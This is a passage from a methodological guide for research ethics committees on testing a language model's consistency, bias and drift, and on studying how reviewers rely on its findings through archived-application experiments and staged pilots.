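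Rewording the prompt shouldn't change which problems the model reports, although it may change the style. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this distinction for business chatbots: a company may want a chatbot to adapt its tone to the customer, but the essential information should stay the same whoever asks. The reworded prompts must mean the same thing as the original. "List the problems" and "List any serious problems" are different instructions, and a model that gives a shorter list in response to the second is working properly.

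Some decisions change between runs even when the files are identical, so the committee has to subtract this variation to estimate the effect of a change such as reordering the documents. Suppose 4% of decisions change when staff submit identical files twice, and 10% change when they reorder the documents. The order of the documents then accounts for roughly 6 of the 10 percentage points.

The direction of the changes can reveal bias. Suppose the committee runs its 220 real applications once under the name of a famous university hospital and again under the name of a small private clinic. The model flags 14 applications only under the clinic's name and 4 only under the university's. Ordinary variation should produce about as many changes in each direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (McNemar's exact test), so the name probably affects the model's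 answers. Before the test, members should remove any studies for which the type of institution matters, such as a trial that needs an intensive-care unit nearby.

### Treating similar cases alike

Two real applications are never identical, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. Committees often disagree about this, so two members should write down their reasons for each pair before they see any output. They might pair the HIV study with a trial of text reminders for people who take hepatitis B tablets. A partner could learn about either illness from a locked phone, and both carry a stigma. Reminders to take vitamins would be a poor match, because revealing them would probably do less harm.

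A difference in one run proves little, since the model might have missed the defect in either application by chance. The committee therefore runs the model five times on each application. If the model finds the phone problem in all five runs on the HIV study and in none on the hepatitis study, it is treating similar cases differently. Finding the problem in four runs on one study and three on the other is not evidence of this.

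Showing the model past decisions, as the Chat-IRB essay proposes, might make its answers more uniform, but it also adds a source of variation. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on requests governed by written rules, with similar past cases in the prompt. Four models tended to follow the outcomes recorded for very similar cases. DeepSeek did so even when told not to rely on them. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the study detected no such tendency, and in one condition Sol moved away from the recorded outcomes.

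The facts of the past cases also affected decisions, even when the prompt left out the outcomes. Surprisingly, all six Claude and GPT models then approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved refusal. This may be because an ordinary request looks weak beside a strong one. Whatever the cause, a model could treat two similar applications differently just because the search returned different precedents.

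To test for this, the committee can submit the HIV study with the same past case three times: once marked "approved", once marked "changes required" and once without an outcome. If the model's findings change to match the label although the rules and facts are the same, the committee should leave outcomes out of the prompt. It should then repeat the test with precedents that have different facts, since removing the labels would not stop the contrast effect.

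### Ten weeks of three models

A supplier can change a hosted model without telling its users. Wiese looked for such changes by sending the same 240 prompts to three models every week for ten weeks. The prompts covered factual questions, reasoning, summaries, code, answers in a fixed format and sensitive requests. Blinded human markers scored the 7,200 responses for correctness. Wiese registered the analysis plan beforehand, including the method for detecting a sudden change.

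One model stayed stable, one improved steadily, and one got worse between weeks 5 and 7. The third model's scores were 0.85 standard deviations lower in week 7, a large drop. A committee that had tested this model in week 4 and relied on the result would have been using a noticeably worse model by week 7.

Occasional checks can miss a temporary drop. Wiese also scored how consistently the models handled 20 sensitive questions. The third model scored 0.91 in week 4, 0.75 in week 7 and 0.88 in week 10, so somebody who checked only in weeks 4 and 10 would have seen a drop of just 0.03.

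The study is good evidence that a hosted model can change within weeks, but weak evidence of how often this happens. It covers only three models, which Wiese does not name, and none of the prompts was an ethics application. No one outside the suppliers can tell what caused the drop. The 7,200 responses also amount to only one per prompt per week, so a change in the answer to any single question could be ordinary variation. The averages over 240 prompts are much more reliable.

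### How many cases and how many runs

The committee can learn a lot about how the model handles one protocol by running it ten times, as in the Japanese pilot, but very little about how it handles others. Extra runs can't replace extra cases when the committee estimates accuracy, because repeated results for the same application are not independent. The committee should therefore run every application twice before running a few of them many times.

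Even then, the estimate for defective applications is rough. The sealed set has 60 real defective applications, so the 5% limit allows three changes between two runs. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 60 is 2% to 14%. The mixed model in the voting table changes its decision on 8% of defects on average, but it would still pass about a quarter of the time by showing three or fewer changes. Five runs give ten pairs to average, which makes a lucky pass less likely.

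The invented committee therefore runs all 280 documents twice, then runs the 60 real defective applications and 60 of the sound ones three more times. The extra marking takes up to 170 hours, though markers can avoid much of it by judging each repeated finding only once. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* similarly recommends at least three to five repeats for high-risk prompts, ideally on different dates. The committee should also vary the time of day, because the load on the server varies. Each run must start in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

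### Recording the configuration

Without a full record of each call, a committee can't tell whether a changed answer comes from the model or from the committee's own software. Fukataki and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary interface, which kept no automatic log of the model, prompt and time, so they had to note the model by hand. A committee should use a programming interface that records each call.

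Besides the prompts and settings on the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, the record should contain the exact model identifier that the supplier's software returns, the date and time of each call, the complete output, and any error or refusal. For a system with retrieval, the committee should also save the passages that the search returned. If the search returns different passages, the model receives a different input even though the user typed the same request (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). With the saved passages, staff can replay the call and find out whether the search or the model caused a change in the answer. The record should include the version of the program that converts files to text for the same reason.

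Staff should also write down default settings, because these can change unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a user who switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying an effort level moves from medium to high effort. No error appears, and the only signs are changes in cost, speed and results. Users can also choose to have another model answer requests that Fable 5.2 refuses. If the committee turns this on, it needs to record which model wrote each answer.

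### When to test again

The committee should use a fixed model identifier instead of a name that always points to the newest version, because this protects against some unannounced changes. It should also check for changes regularly. The invented committee picks 40 applications that the model got right in all five runs, half of them defective and half sound. Suppose further runs show that the model gets 2% of these wrong through ordinary variation. A monthly check would then produce four or more errors by chance less than 1% of the time, so the committee does a complete retest if it sees that many. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the check would detect the change about 87% of the time. It would detect a rise to 5% only about 14% of the time, so passing the check doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

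The table shows what the committee does after other changes. A complete retest repeats the accuracy and consistency tests, preferably with applications from the reserve or the latest year.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Complete |
| Different effort level, or a change to the voting rule | Complete |
| New instructions that affect every application | Complete, after trying them on the development set |
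| One new rule or policy in the document store | Partial: applications that the rule affects, some that it does not affect, and the pairs of similar cases. People first update the reference answers. |
| New file converter or form template | Partial: 60 applications in the old and new formats |
| Same model from another cloud supplier | Partial: the 120 applications that already have five runs. Complete if more decisions change than between ordinary runs. |

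A new version needs a complete retest even if the supplier describes it as an easy upgrade. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, but warns that its answers are longer by default and that it reasons before answering unless users turn this off. It also tells users to remove old instructions that ask the model to double-check its work, because they make the new model check too much. A prompt that the committee tuned for the old version could therefore make the new one perform worse. Until the new version passes, the committee should keep using the old one if the supplier still offers it, or otherwise review without the model.

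## Testing reviewers with and without the model

Suppose the invented committee's model passes its accuracy and consistency tests and catches 110 of the year's 120 defective applications. The committee still doesn't know how many its reviewers will catch with the model's help. A reviewer may dismiss a correct finding, accept a false one, or stop looking for problems the model didn't list. The table assumes one serious defect per defective application and shows how the same model could lead to very different results.

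| How the reviewers work | Found, of the 110 defects the model lists | Found, of the 10 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| With the model, accepting every correct finding and searching as carefully as before | 110 | 9 | 119 |
| With the model, accepting most correct findings but searching less | 104 | 6 | 110 |
| With the model, dismissing many correct findings and searching less | 93 | 5 | 98 |

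Reviewers who accept most of the model's correct findings but search less themselves would find 110 defects instead of 100, so the model would look like a success in a study that reported only the total. But they would find only 60% of the defects that the model misses, compared with 90% when they work alone. They would find 13 more of the defects that the model catches and three fewer of those it misses. If the 13 are missing consent elements and the three are risks like the message on the locked phone, participants could be worse protected even though reviewers find more defects overall.

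The total depends on three numbers:

*R* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

where *R* is the share of defects that reviewers find, *s* the model's sensitivity, *a* the share of listed defects that they accept, and *u* the share of unlisted defects that they find themselves. A test of the model alone measures only *s*. If *a* is 95% and *u* is 60%, the reviewers would do worse than they do alone once the model's sensitivity fell below about two-thirds. That could happen after a bad update if they went on trusting the model as before.

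### What happens when people work with AI

In a well-known example from medicine, a good model barely helped its users. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. The 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Later studies have been more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and the benefits may be larger when doctors have training in AI or a way of working designed around it.

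The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, who combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because picking the better of two scores after an experiment tends to favour a score raised by chance. Still, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found a similar gap of 0.23 for mostly older kinds of AI.

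These averages give an ethics committee reason to expect some benefit, but the committee can't use them to predict how much. Results varied enormously between experiments, which measured different outcomes, including accuracy, speed and creative quality. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In an exploratory analysis, people gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is worth testing in ethics review. A committee could, for instance, have the model compare documents while its members look for unaddressed risks.

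No published study appears to have compared ethics-committee members' reviews with and without a language model. In the Japanese pilot and the British study of information sheets, people marked the model's answers. In *Mirror*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system for ethics review and likewise had experts assess its reports on 100 real applications and ten invented ones.

### A study on archived applications

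The invented committee recruits 60 reviewers from its own members and from other committees. Each reads nine archived applications as first submitted. They review three without the model, three with the model's list from the start, and three with the list only after writing their own comments. No reviewer receives an application they have seen before. Because the reviewers are research participants, the study may need ethics approval.

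The study uses 60 applications. Twenty have a serious defect that the model lists, 20 have one that it misses, and 20 are sound, although the model wrongly flags half of these. Three reviewers read each application without the model's list, three get the list before they read, and three get it afterwards. Every reviewer reads one application of each kind under each of these conditions. Staff rotate the assignments because the easier applications might otherwise end up in one condition and make it look better.

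The order of the conditions also has to vary, because reviewers improve with practice and get tired. A third of the reviewers start with each condition. Order can still affect the results, since a reviewer who has just seen the model flag a locked phone may look for the same risk in the next application they read alone. The committee can check for this by analysing each reviewer's first three applications separately.

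A simpler design would have everyone review an application alone and then again with the model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* did this with 42 doctors, who went through the same 40 cases twice in one day. Some of them might have corrected their mistakes on a second look even without the model. To separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the model, the invented committee asks reviewers who work alone to reread the application once before submitting their comments.

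The model's errors should be real ones where possible. Staff can use defects that the model misses in every run, or the output of a single run that missed a defect. Deleting a correct finding from the model's list is less suitable, because a defect that the model normally catches may be easy for reviewers to find themselves, and the study would then underestimate the danger. If there are too few real misses, staff can insert defects and keep those that the model misses.

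Reviewers know that the list may be wrong, but not how often. In this study it is wrong for half of the applications, whereas in a normal year the model would miss a defect in only ten of 600. A reviewer who leads the review of 30 applications a year would encounter one about every two years, and would probably be less alert than during an experiment. The committee can reduce this difference in alertness by starting with a few practice applications on which the model is right, but the study may still make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in daily work.

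The committee decides in advance how to count each outcome.

| Outcome | How the committee counts it |
|---|---|
| Serious defects found | Defects in the reviewer's final comments, separately for those that the model lists and those that it misses |
| False alarms | Wrong or irrelevant findings in the final comments, whoever raised them first |
| Time | Minutes from opening the file to submitting the comments, including time spent checking the list |
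| Confidence | The reviewer's estimate of the chance that no serious defect remains unmentioned |
| Correct advice rejected | Right findings on the list that the reviewer leaves out |
| Wrong advice accepted | False findings on the list that the reviewer passes on |

Reviewers' confidence is useful only when compared with their results. If they are on average 95% sure that they have found every defect in an application, but a fifth of the applications still have a defect they didn't mention, they are overconfident. The committee should check whether the gap between confidence and results is wider with the model than without it.

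The software can also record how people work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) studied 77 people using a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often skipped the initial reading and pasted in whole paragraphs. An ethics committee could log which documents a reviewer opens before accepting a finding. Opinion surveys can't replace these measurements. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from a computer-science conference, in which respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, but people can like a review that overlooks a serious error.

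### Showing the list before or after the first reading

The closest published experiment is on code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers checked short programs containing planted faults. Like ethics reviewers, they had to search a document without knowing how many problems it contained. They worked without help, with comments written by ChatGPT, or with a list of every planted fault, which they believed had been generated automatically. Each condition had 24 reviews.

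ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those without help. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and named more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also looked in fewer places, commenting on 371 different lines of code compared with 484 for developers without help. Starting from a list of comments didn't make developers more confident or save them time, because they had to check each point. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an industrial study of automated review in 4,335 sets of code changes found that the changes took longer on average to close.

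Tufano and colleagues sensibly suggest showing the automatic review only after people have submitted their own comments, but they did not test this. Their result on planted faults is also too imprecise to show whether ChatGPT's comments help. The comments could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a fault, so a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding it alone could have anywhere from about a 33% to a 66% chance with them. A current model would probably list many more of the faults, and developers given the complete list reported nearly all of them. The narrowing of reviewers' attention is the finding most likely to carry over to ethics review, because a better list could give people even less reason to look elsewhere.

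Reviewers may ignore a list that arrives later. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 peer reviews at the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The feedback appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and pointed out vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

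Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the typical effect. Papers in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

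The experiment is strong evidence that most busy reviewers will not revise finished work. It did not test defect finding, because the designers told the system not to suggest new criticisms. An ethics committee can also ask more of its reviewers than ICLR did. The invented committee's intended-use statement already requires the lead reviewer to accept or reject every finding and record why.

Reviewers who know they will see the list afterwards may also read less carefully the first time. The committee can measure this by comparing their first comments with those of reviewers who work alone on the same applications. It should not let reviewers' preferences decide when the list is shown, because the order they find most convenient may also narrow their search. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to see the model's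 review at the start rather than ask for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### When people follow wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides errors of over-reliance into commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. Recent medical trials mostly measure commission errors, so their results are more relevant to false findings that reviewers accept than to defects they overlook.

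In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer 16 skin-disease questions each, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

Two measures separate good reliance on the model from bad. Doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Ideally both figures would be 100%. An ethics committee can calculate the same measures if reviewers write their own comments before seeing the list, because it then has their judgement from before and after.

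The results depended heavily on whether the doctor thought a source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switches to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

This matters because the invented committee requires its model to cite passages. A real passage can make a false finding more persuasive, for instance if the model quotes "four blood samples" correctly but overlooks a later page that explains the difference. However, doctors who had the right answer received wrong advice in only 48 cases, and the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. The committee can test the effect directly by showing some reviewers the findings without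 the citations.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. This covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

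Warnings about specific cases may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark, which resembles a general warning, and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. For an ethics committee, a traffic light beside each of the model's findings could expose false alarms, but it would not reveal defects the model missed.

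Making people more sceptical is not enough, because they may reject good advice along with bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. People overrode 39% of its wrong advice, but also 28% of its right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, their overrides introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. Changing how the advice was displayed did not help people tell right advice from wrong. With one display they followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice, and with another they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. A committee that reports only how often its reviewers disagree with the model could therefore mistake stubbornness for careful checking.

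Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Less experienced people may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. An ethics committee should include new, experienced and lay members in its study and analyse each group's results separately.

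### How many reviewers and how many applications

The invented committee mainly wants to know whether reviewers find fewer of the defects that the model misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions at the usual 5% level, it needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

readings in each condition, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of defects found. For a fall from 90% to 60%, this gives 29. The study has 60, because readings by the same person or of the same application are not independent.

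A rise in the total from 83% to 92% is much harder to detect and would take about 240 readings of defective applications in each condition. The study has only 120, and in half of them the defect is one that the model misses. To estimate the total for a normal year, the committee has to weight the results for listed and missed defects 110 to 10. It could get a reliable answer about the total only by pooling its study with those of other committees. The study already takes 1,080 hours, for 540 readings at two hours each.

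More reviewers can't make up for too few applications. Suppose the model's effect varies across applications with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With three applications, the 95% margin of error would be at least 23 points (1.96 × 20 / √3), even with a thousand reviewers. With 20 applications, the minimum falls to about 9 points. The Pakistani trial had 44 doctors but only three wrong recommendations, so its result could have been quite different with three other errors.

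The same applies to reviewers. If three people read 200 applications each and one of them ignores the model, the study will measure the model's effect on those three well but provide little evidence about the rest of the committee. The analysis should therefore allow the model's effect to vary between reviewers and between applications.

### Skill and deliberation

An experiment that lasts a few days can't show whether members gradually lose their ethical skills, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues fear. They respond that using a model for routine checks gives members more time for complex, sensitive or high-risk cases.

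The reply is plausible for some uses. If a model finds the HIV study's missing poster before submission, the committee's staff avoid a round of correspondence. But the invented committee's reviewers read every application as before and then spend up to 80 hours a year checking flags, so this use frees no time for discussion. Even when a model saves time, members may spend it on something other than discussion. A committee can check this by recording how many minutes of its meetings go to missing documents and inconsistencies, and how many to risk, consent and fairness, for several months before and after it introduces the model.

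Deliberation could also suffer if everyone starts from the same list, because a committee gains from having several readers only if they notice different things. Suppose that, without the model, two members each find 90% of the defects it misses. If their errors are unrelated, they will both overlook only 1% of these defects. If seeing the model's list reduces each member's detection rate to 60%, they will both overlook 16% with errors still unrelated, and up to 40% if the list draws their attention away from the same places.

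Committees could test this in mock meetings like those in the Health Research Authority's Shared Ethical Debate exercises. Ten committees would discuss an application with the model's list and ten without it. Observers would count the serious defects each committee found, the valid points it raised that were not on the list, and the members who contributed. Greater agreement among the committees with the list would not be enough to show that the list helped, since they might all have overlooked the same defect.

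A committee can measure its members' skill by having them review a few archived applications without the model, once before the model comes into use and every six months afterwards. Each round needs different applications of similar difficulty. The committee also needs a comparison group that never uses the model, because members' skill changes with experience. Small losses would be hard to detect. Showing that the share of defective applications caught had fallen from 83% to 75% would take nearly 370 readings of such applications in each group, more than one committee could manage. New members deserve particular attention because people who have always had the model's list may never learn to review without it.

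Vaccaro and colleagues say their meta-analysis does not establish any effect on learning or on whether people keep their skills. Using a model could also affect applicants. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* asks how using AI to write an ethics application changes researchers' understanding of the requirements and their behaviour when ethical problems arise in practice. A team that lets a model write its privacy section may submit a better application and still not know what to do when a participant's partner reads one of the messages.

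## Running a pilot in a working committee

In the study on archived applications, staff have prepared the files, the reviewers know they are in an experiment, and no research team is waiting for an answer. A pilot is a small, time-limited use of the model in real work. It shows whether the committee can run the model in an ordinary week and whether a larger trial is workable.

Two medical guidelines are useful for designing a pilot. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement: extension to randomised pilot and feasibility trials*, ask researchers to state beforehand which results would let them go on to a full trial, and to justify the size of the pilot. They advise against using a pilot to test whether a treatment works, because pilots are too small for that. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *DECIDE-AI*, cover the first live use of AI that supports clinical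 decisions. They ask researchers to record how people used the system, how often they followed its advice, what went wrong, what changed during the study and whether users got better with practice.

### Three stages

The invented committee moves from one stage to the next only if the results allow it.

| | Shadow run | Limited use | Comparative trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model processes new applications, but nobody deciding on them sees its output. | Ten lead reviewers use the model's list. Everything still gets a full human review. | Several committees compare reviews with and without the list. |
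| Entry conditions | The model has met its accuracy and consistency marks, reviewers did not do worse with it on archived files, and the supplier has accepted written terms on confidentiality. | The shadow run met its criteria, and the model and prompt have not changed since. | Limited use met its criteria, and the committees have registered a plan with one main outcome. |
| Duration | 60 applications, about five weeks | 60 applications, about ten weeks | About 2,400 applications, or five months for ten such committees |
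| Reasons to halt | A document reaches someone without permission to see it, a decision-maker sees the output, or the supplier changes the model. | A leak or a model change, an invented citation in a letter to an applicant, or five serious defects missed by reviewers. | A leak or a model change, or an interim check that shows more missed defects with the list. |
| Who may halt it | The chair or the staff member in charge | The chair, the staff member in charge, or any reviewer for their own applications | An independent monitoring group, or any committee for itself |

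Nobody who bought or built the tool can overrule a halt, and restarting takes a vote of the committee.

In the shadow run, only the staff running the pilot can open the model's findings. NHS England's *System testing of AI technologies*, which describes a project with the Health Research Authority (HRA), lists this "shadow mode" among the techniques to investigate for clinical AI. If the reviewers of the HIV study overlooked the message on the locked phone and the model listed it, keeping that finding secret would leave participants exposed. The committee therefore records its decision first. Before the letter goes out, someone outside the review reads any of the model's findings that the committee did not raise and takes anything serious to the chair.

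Staff can learn from the number of flags before anyone judges whether each flag is correct. A model that exactly meets the committee's marks would flag about 23 of 60 applications (11 of 12 defective ones and 12 of 48 sound ones). It would flag more than 31 only about 1% of the time. If it flags 40, the live files probably differ from the test files, and staff should find out how before any reviewer sees the output.

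For limited use, the committee picks ten of its 20 lead reviewers at random, since volunteers would probably like the tool more than their colleagues do. Each leads the review of about six applications, which is enough to see whether checking gets faster with practice. They write their own comments before opening the list, as the intended-use statement requires. A second person reads every application without the list, which takes 120 hours, and passes anything the lead reviewer missed to the chair before the decision.

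The committee expects 12 serious defects among 60 applications. Reviewers working alone miss one in six, so they would miss about two. At that rate, they would miss five or more only about 4% of the time, so the committee halts the pilot at five misses. This safeguard is weak, because even if the list doubled the reviewers' miss rate, they would reach five misses only 37% of the time.

### What sixty applications can show

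Sixty applications are enough to measure uptake, the share of applications on which the reviewer uses the list as intended. If uptake is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 10 percentage points. The margin grows if a few reviewers use the list every time and others never do. With six applications per reviewer and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2 and the margin is about 14 points. Spreading the applications over all 20 reviewers would reduce the margin to about 12 points, but each reviewer would have only three chances to practise.

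A pilot of 60 applications provides very little evidence about missed defects. Even if the reviewers and the model together miss none of the 12 serious defects expected, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%, because a process with that rate would still miss none 5% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22). Reviewers who gained nothing from the model would have an 11% chance of missing none. To show that the miss rate is below the 8% that its accuracy mark allows, the committee would need 35 serious defects in a row without a miss, or about 175 applications. A batch of 60 could also easily contain as few as six serious defects or as many as 18.

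### Go, amend or stop

A pilot should therefore be judged mainly on feasibility. The committee writes the criteria before the first live application arrives. The rows that concern reviewers apply only to limited use.

| Measure, over 60 applications | Go | Amend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that the software processes without help from staff | 57 or more | 51–56 | 50 or fewer |
| Applications on which the reviewer comments first, then answers every finding | 48 or more | 36–47 | 35 or fewer |
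| Average time to check a flagged application | Up to 20 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes |
| Applications flagged | 31 or fewer | 32–40 | 41 or more |
| Reviewers who want to continue, of ten | 7 or more | 5–6 | 4 or fewer |
| Applicants who refuse, of the first 60 asked | 6 or fewer | 7–12 | 13 or more |
| Invented citations | None | Reviewers catch them all before the letter goes out | One reaches an applicant |
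| Serious defects that reviewers miss | 2 or fewer | 3–4 | 5 or more |

One "stop" ends the pilot. After an "amend", the committee fixes the problem and repeats the stage on 60 new applications. A second "amend" on the same measure also ends the pilot. Without that limit, a committee that has already spent money on a tool could keep amending for years.

The middle column is there because small samples are unreliable. If true uptake were 80%, the committee would still fall short of 48 applications about 42% of the time, which would be a poor reason to abandon the tool. If true uptake were only 70%, it would reach 48 about 6% of the time. Staff should also record why each file failed, because nine failures caused by one faulty converter are easier to fix than nine with different causes.

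### Measuring impact

A committee can run a model smoothly and gain nothing from it. Four outcomes would show a real effect, and each can mislead.

Days to decision need to be split by type of review, and also into time with the committee and time with the researchers. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) splits them both ways. The table shows new submissions that reached a final decision in the third quarter of 2026.

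| Type of review | Number | Median days | Range | Three-quarters finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 22 | 1–109 | 41 days |
| Expedited | 32 | 5 | 0–108 | 11 days |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 | 0–50 | 17 days |

With numbers like these, one slow research team can change a quarter's result. If the times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the full-board figures imply a standard deviation of ln(41/22) / 0.674, or about 0.92. A trial would then need 15.7 × (0.92 / ln 0.8)², or about 270, full-board applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in the median. At nine applications a quarter, Boston University would need 15 years to fill both groups.

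Britain has far more applications. According to the HRA's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026), ethics committees gave 3,990 final opinions in 2025, 3.1% more than in 2024. The median time was 29 days for commercially sponsored studies and 28 for others. Studies on the faster "proportionate review" route took 20 days, and amendments to approved studies took 19. These medians are already less than half the 60-day target, so a model has limited room to shorten them.

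The number of query rounds can fall for good or bad reasons. If the first letter to the HIV team covers both the phone and the blood samples, the team can fix both problems at once and save a round. But reviewers who have stopped looking for problems also send fewer queries, so the committee has to consider this number alongside the number of defects found.

Defects found after approval matter most, but they may emerge only months later, through an amendment, a complaint or an injury to a participant. Rereading approved studies is quicker than waiting for defects to emerge, but it may find too few to show an improvement. The hypothetical committee misses 20 serious defects in 600 applications, so rereading 60 would find only about two.

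To compare the quality of letters, two people who don't know which letters involved the model can score each query on whether it names the problem, cites the passage, gives the reason, and says what change would satisfy the committee. A query such as "Please strengthen privacy protections" does none of these.

Applicants can judge letters too. Boston University asks researchers whether its requests for changes were clear, and 79% strongly agreed in the first half of 2026. The share who strongly agreed that the review time was acceptable rose from 66% to 74% between one half-year and the next, but the share who disagreed also rose, from 7% to 9%. The university calls the scores broadly consistent with the previous period, so a committee that saw the same eight-point rise after introducing a model should not take it as evidence of success.

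### Comparing review with and without the model

Comparing the months before the model arrived with the months after is easiest, but it mixes the model's effect with the effects of anything else that changed. For example, new regulations for British drug trials took effect on 28 April 2026, and the HRA changed how it reports the time taken for them. It warned that total times might look longer for a while, so a committee that introduced a model that week could appear to have become slower. Committees also tend to seek help when their backlog is at its worst, and it would usually shrink after that even without a model.

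Faster approvals at Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), illustrate the problem. In October 2025 the agency announced that the average time to approve a trial had fallen from 91 days to 41. It credited AI and other reforms together in *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025) dates the two figures to 2018 and June 2025.

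Most of the fall seems to have had a cause other than AI. Lee, Lam and colleagues, who work at the two agencies, describe the history in *The Evolution of Digital Transformation to Support the UK Clinical Trials Regulation*. In 2018 the MHRA and the ethics committees began to review applications in parallel instead of one after the other. In a pilot of 100 applications, this cut the average from 91 days to 54, which is 37 of the 50 days saved. In 2023 the MHRA added a 14-day route for some lower-risk trials and a dashboard that warns staff of approaching deadlines. AI can account for at most part of the remaining 13 days, though this estimate is rough because the pilot applications may not have been typical.

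The study that the MHRA published alongside the announcement can't be used to isolate the effect of AI either. It covers 4,617 applications assessed between September 2023 and August 2024, and the MHRA wrote in October 2025 that AI was "now being introduced". AI may well be saving assessors time, but nobody can tell how much from these figures.

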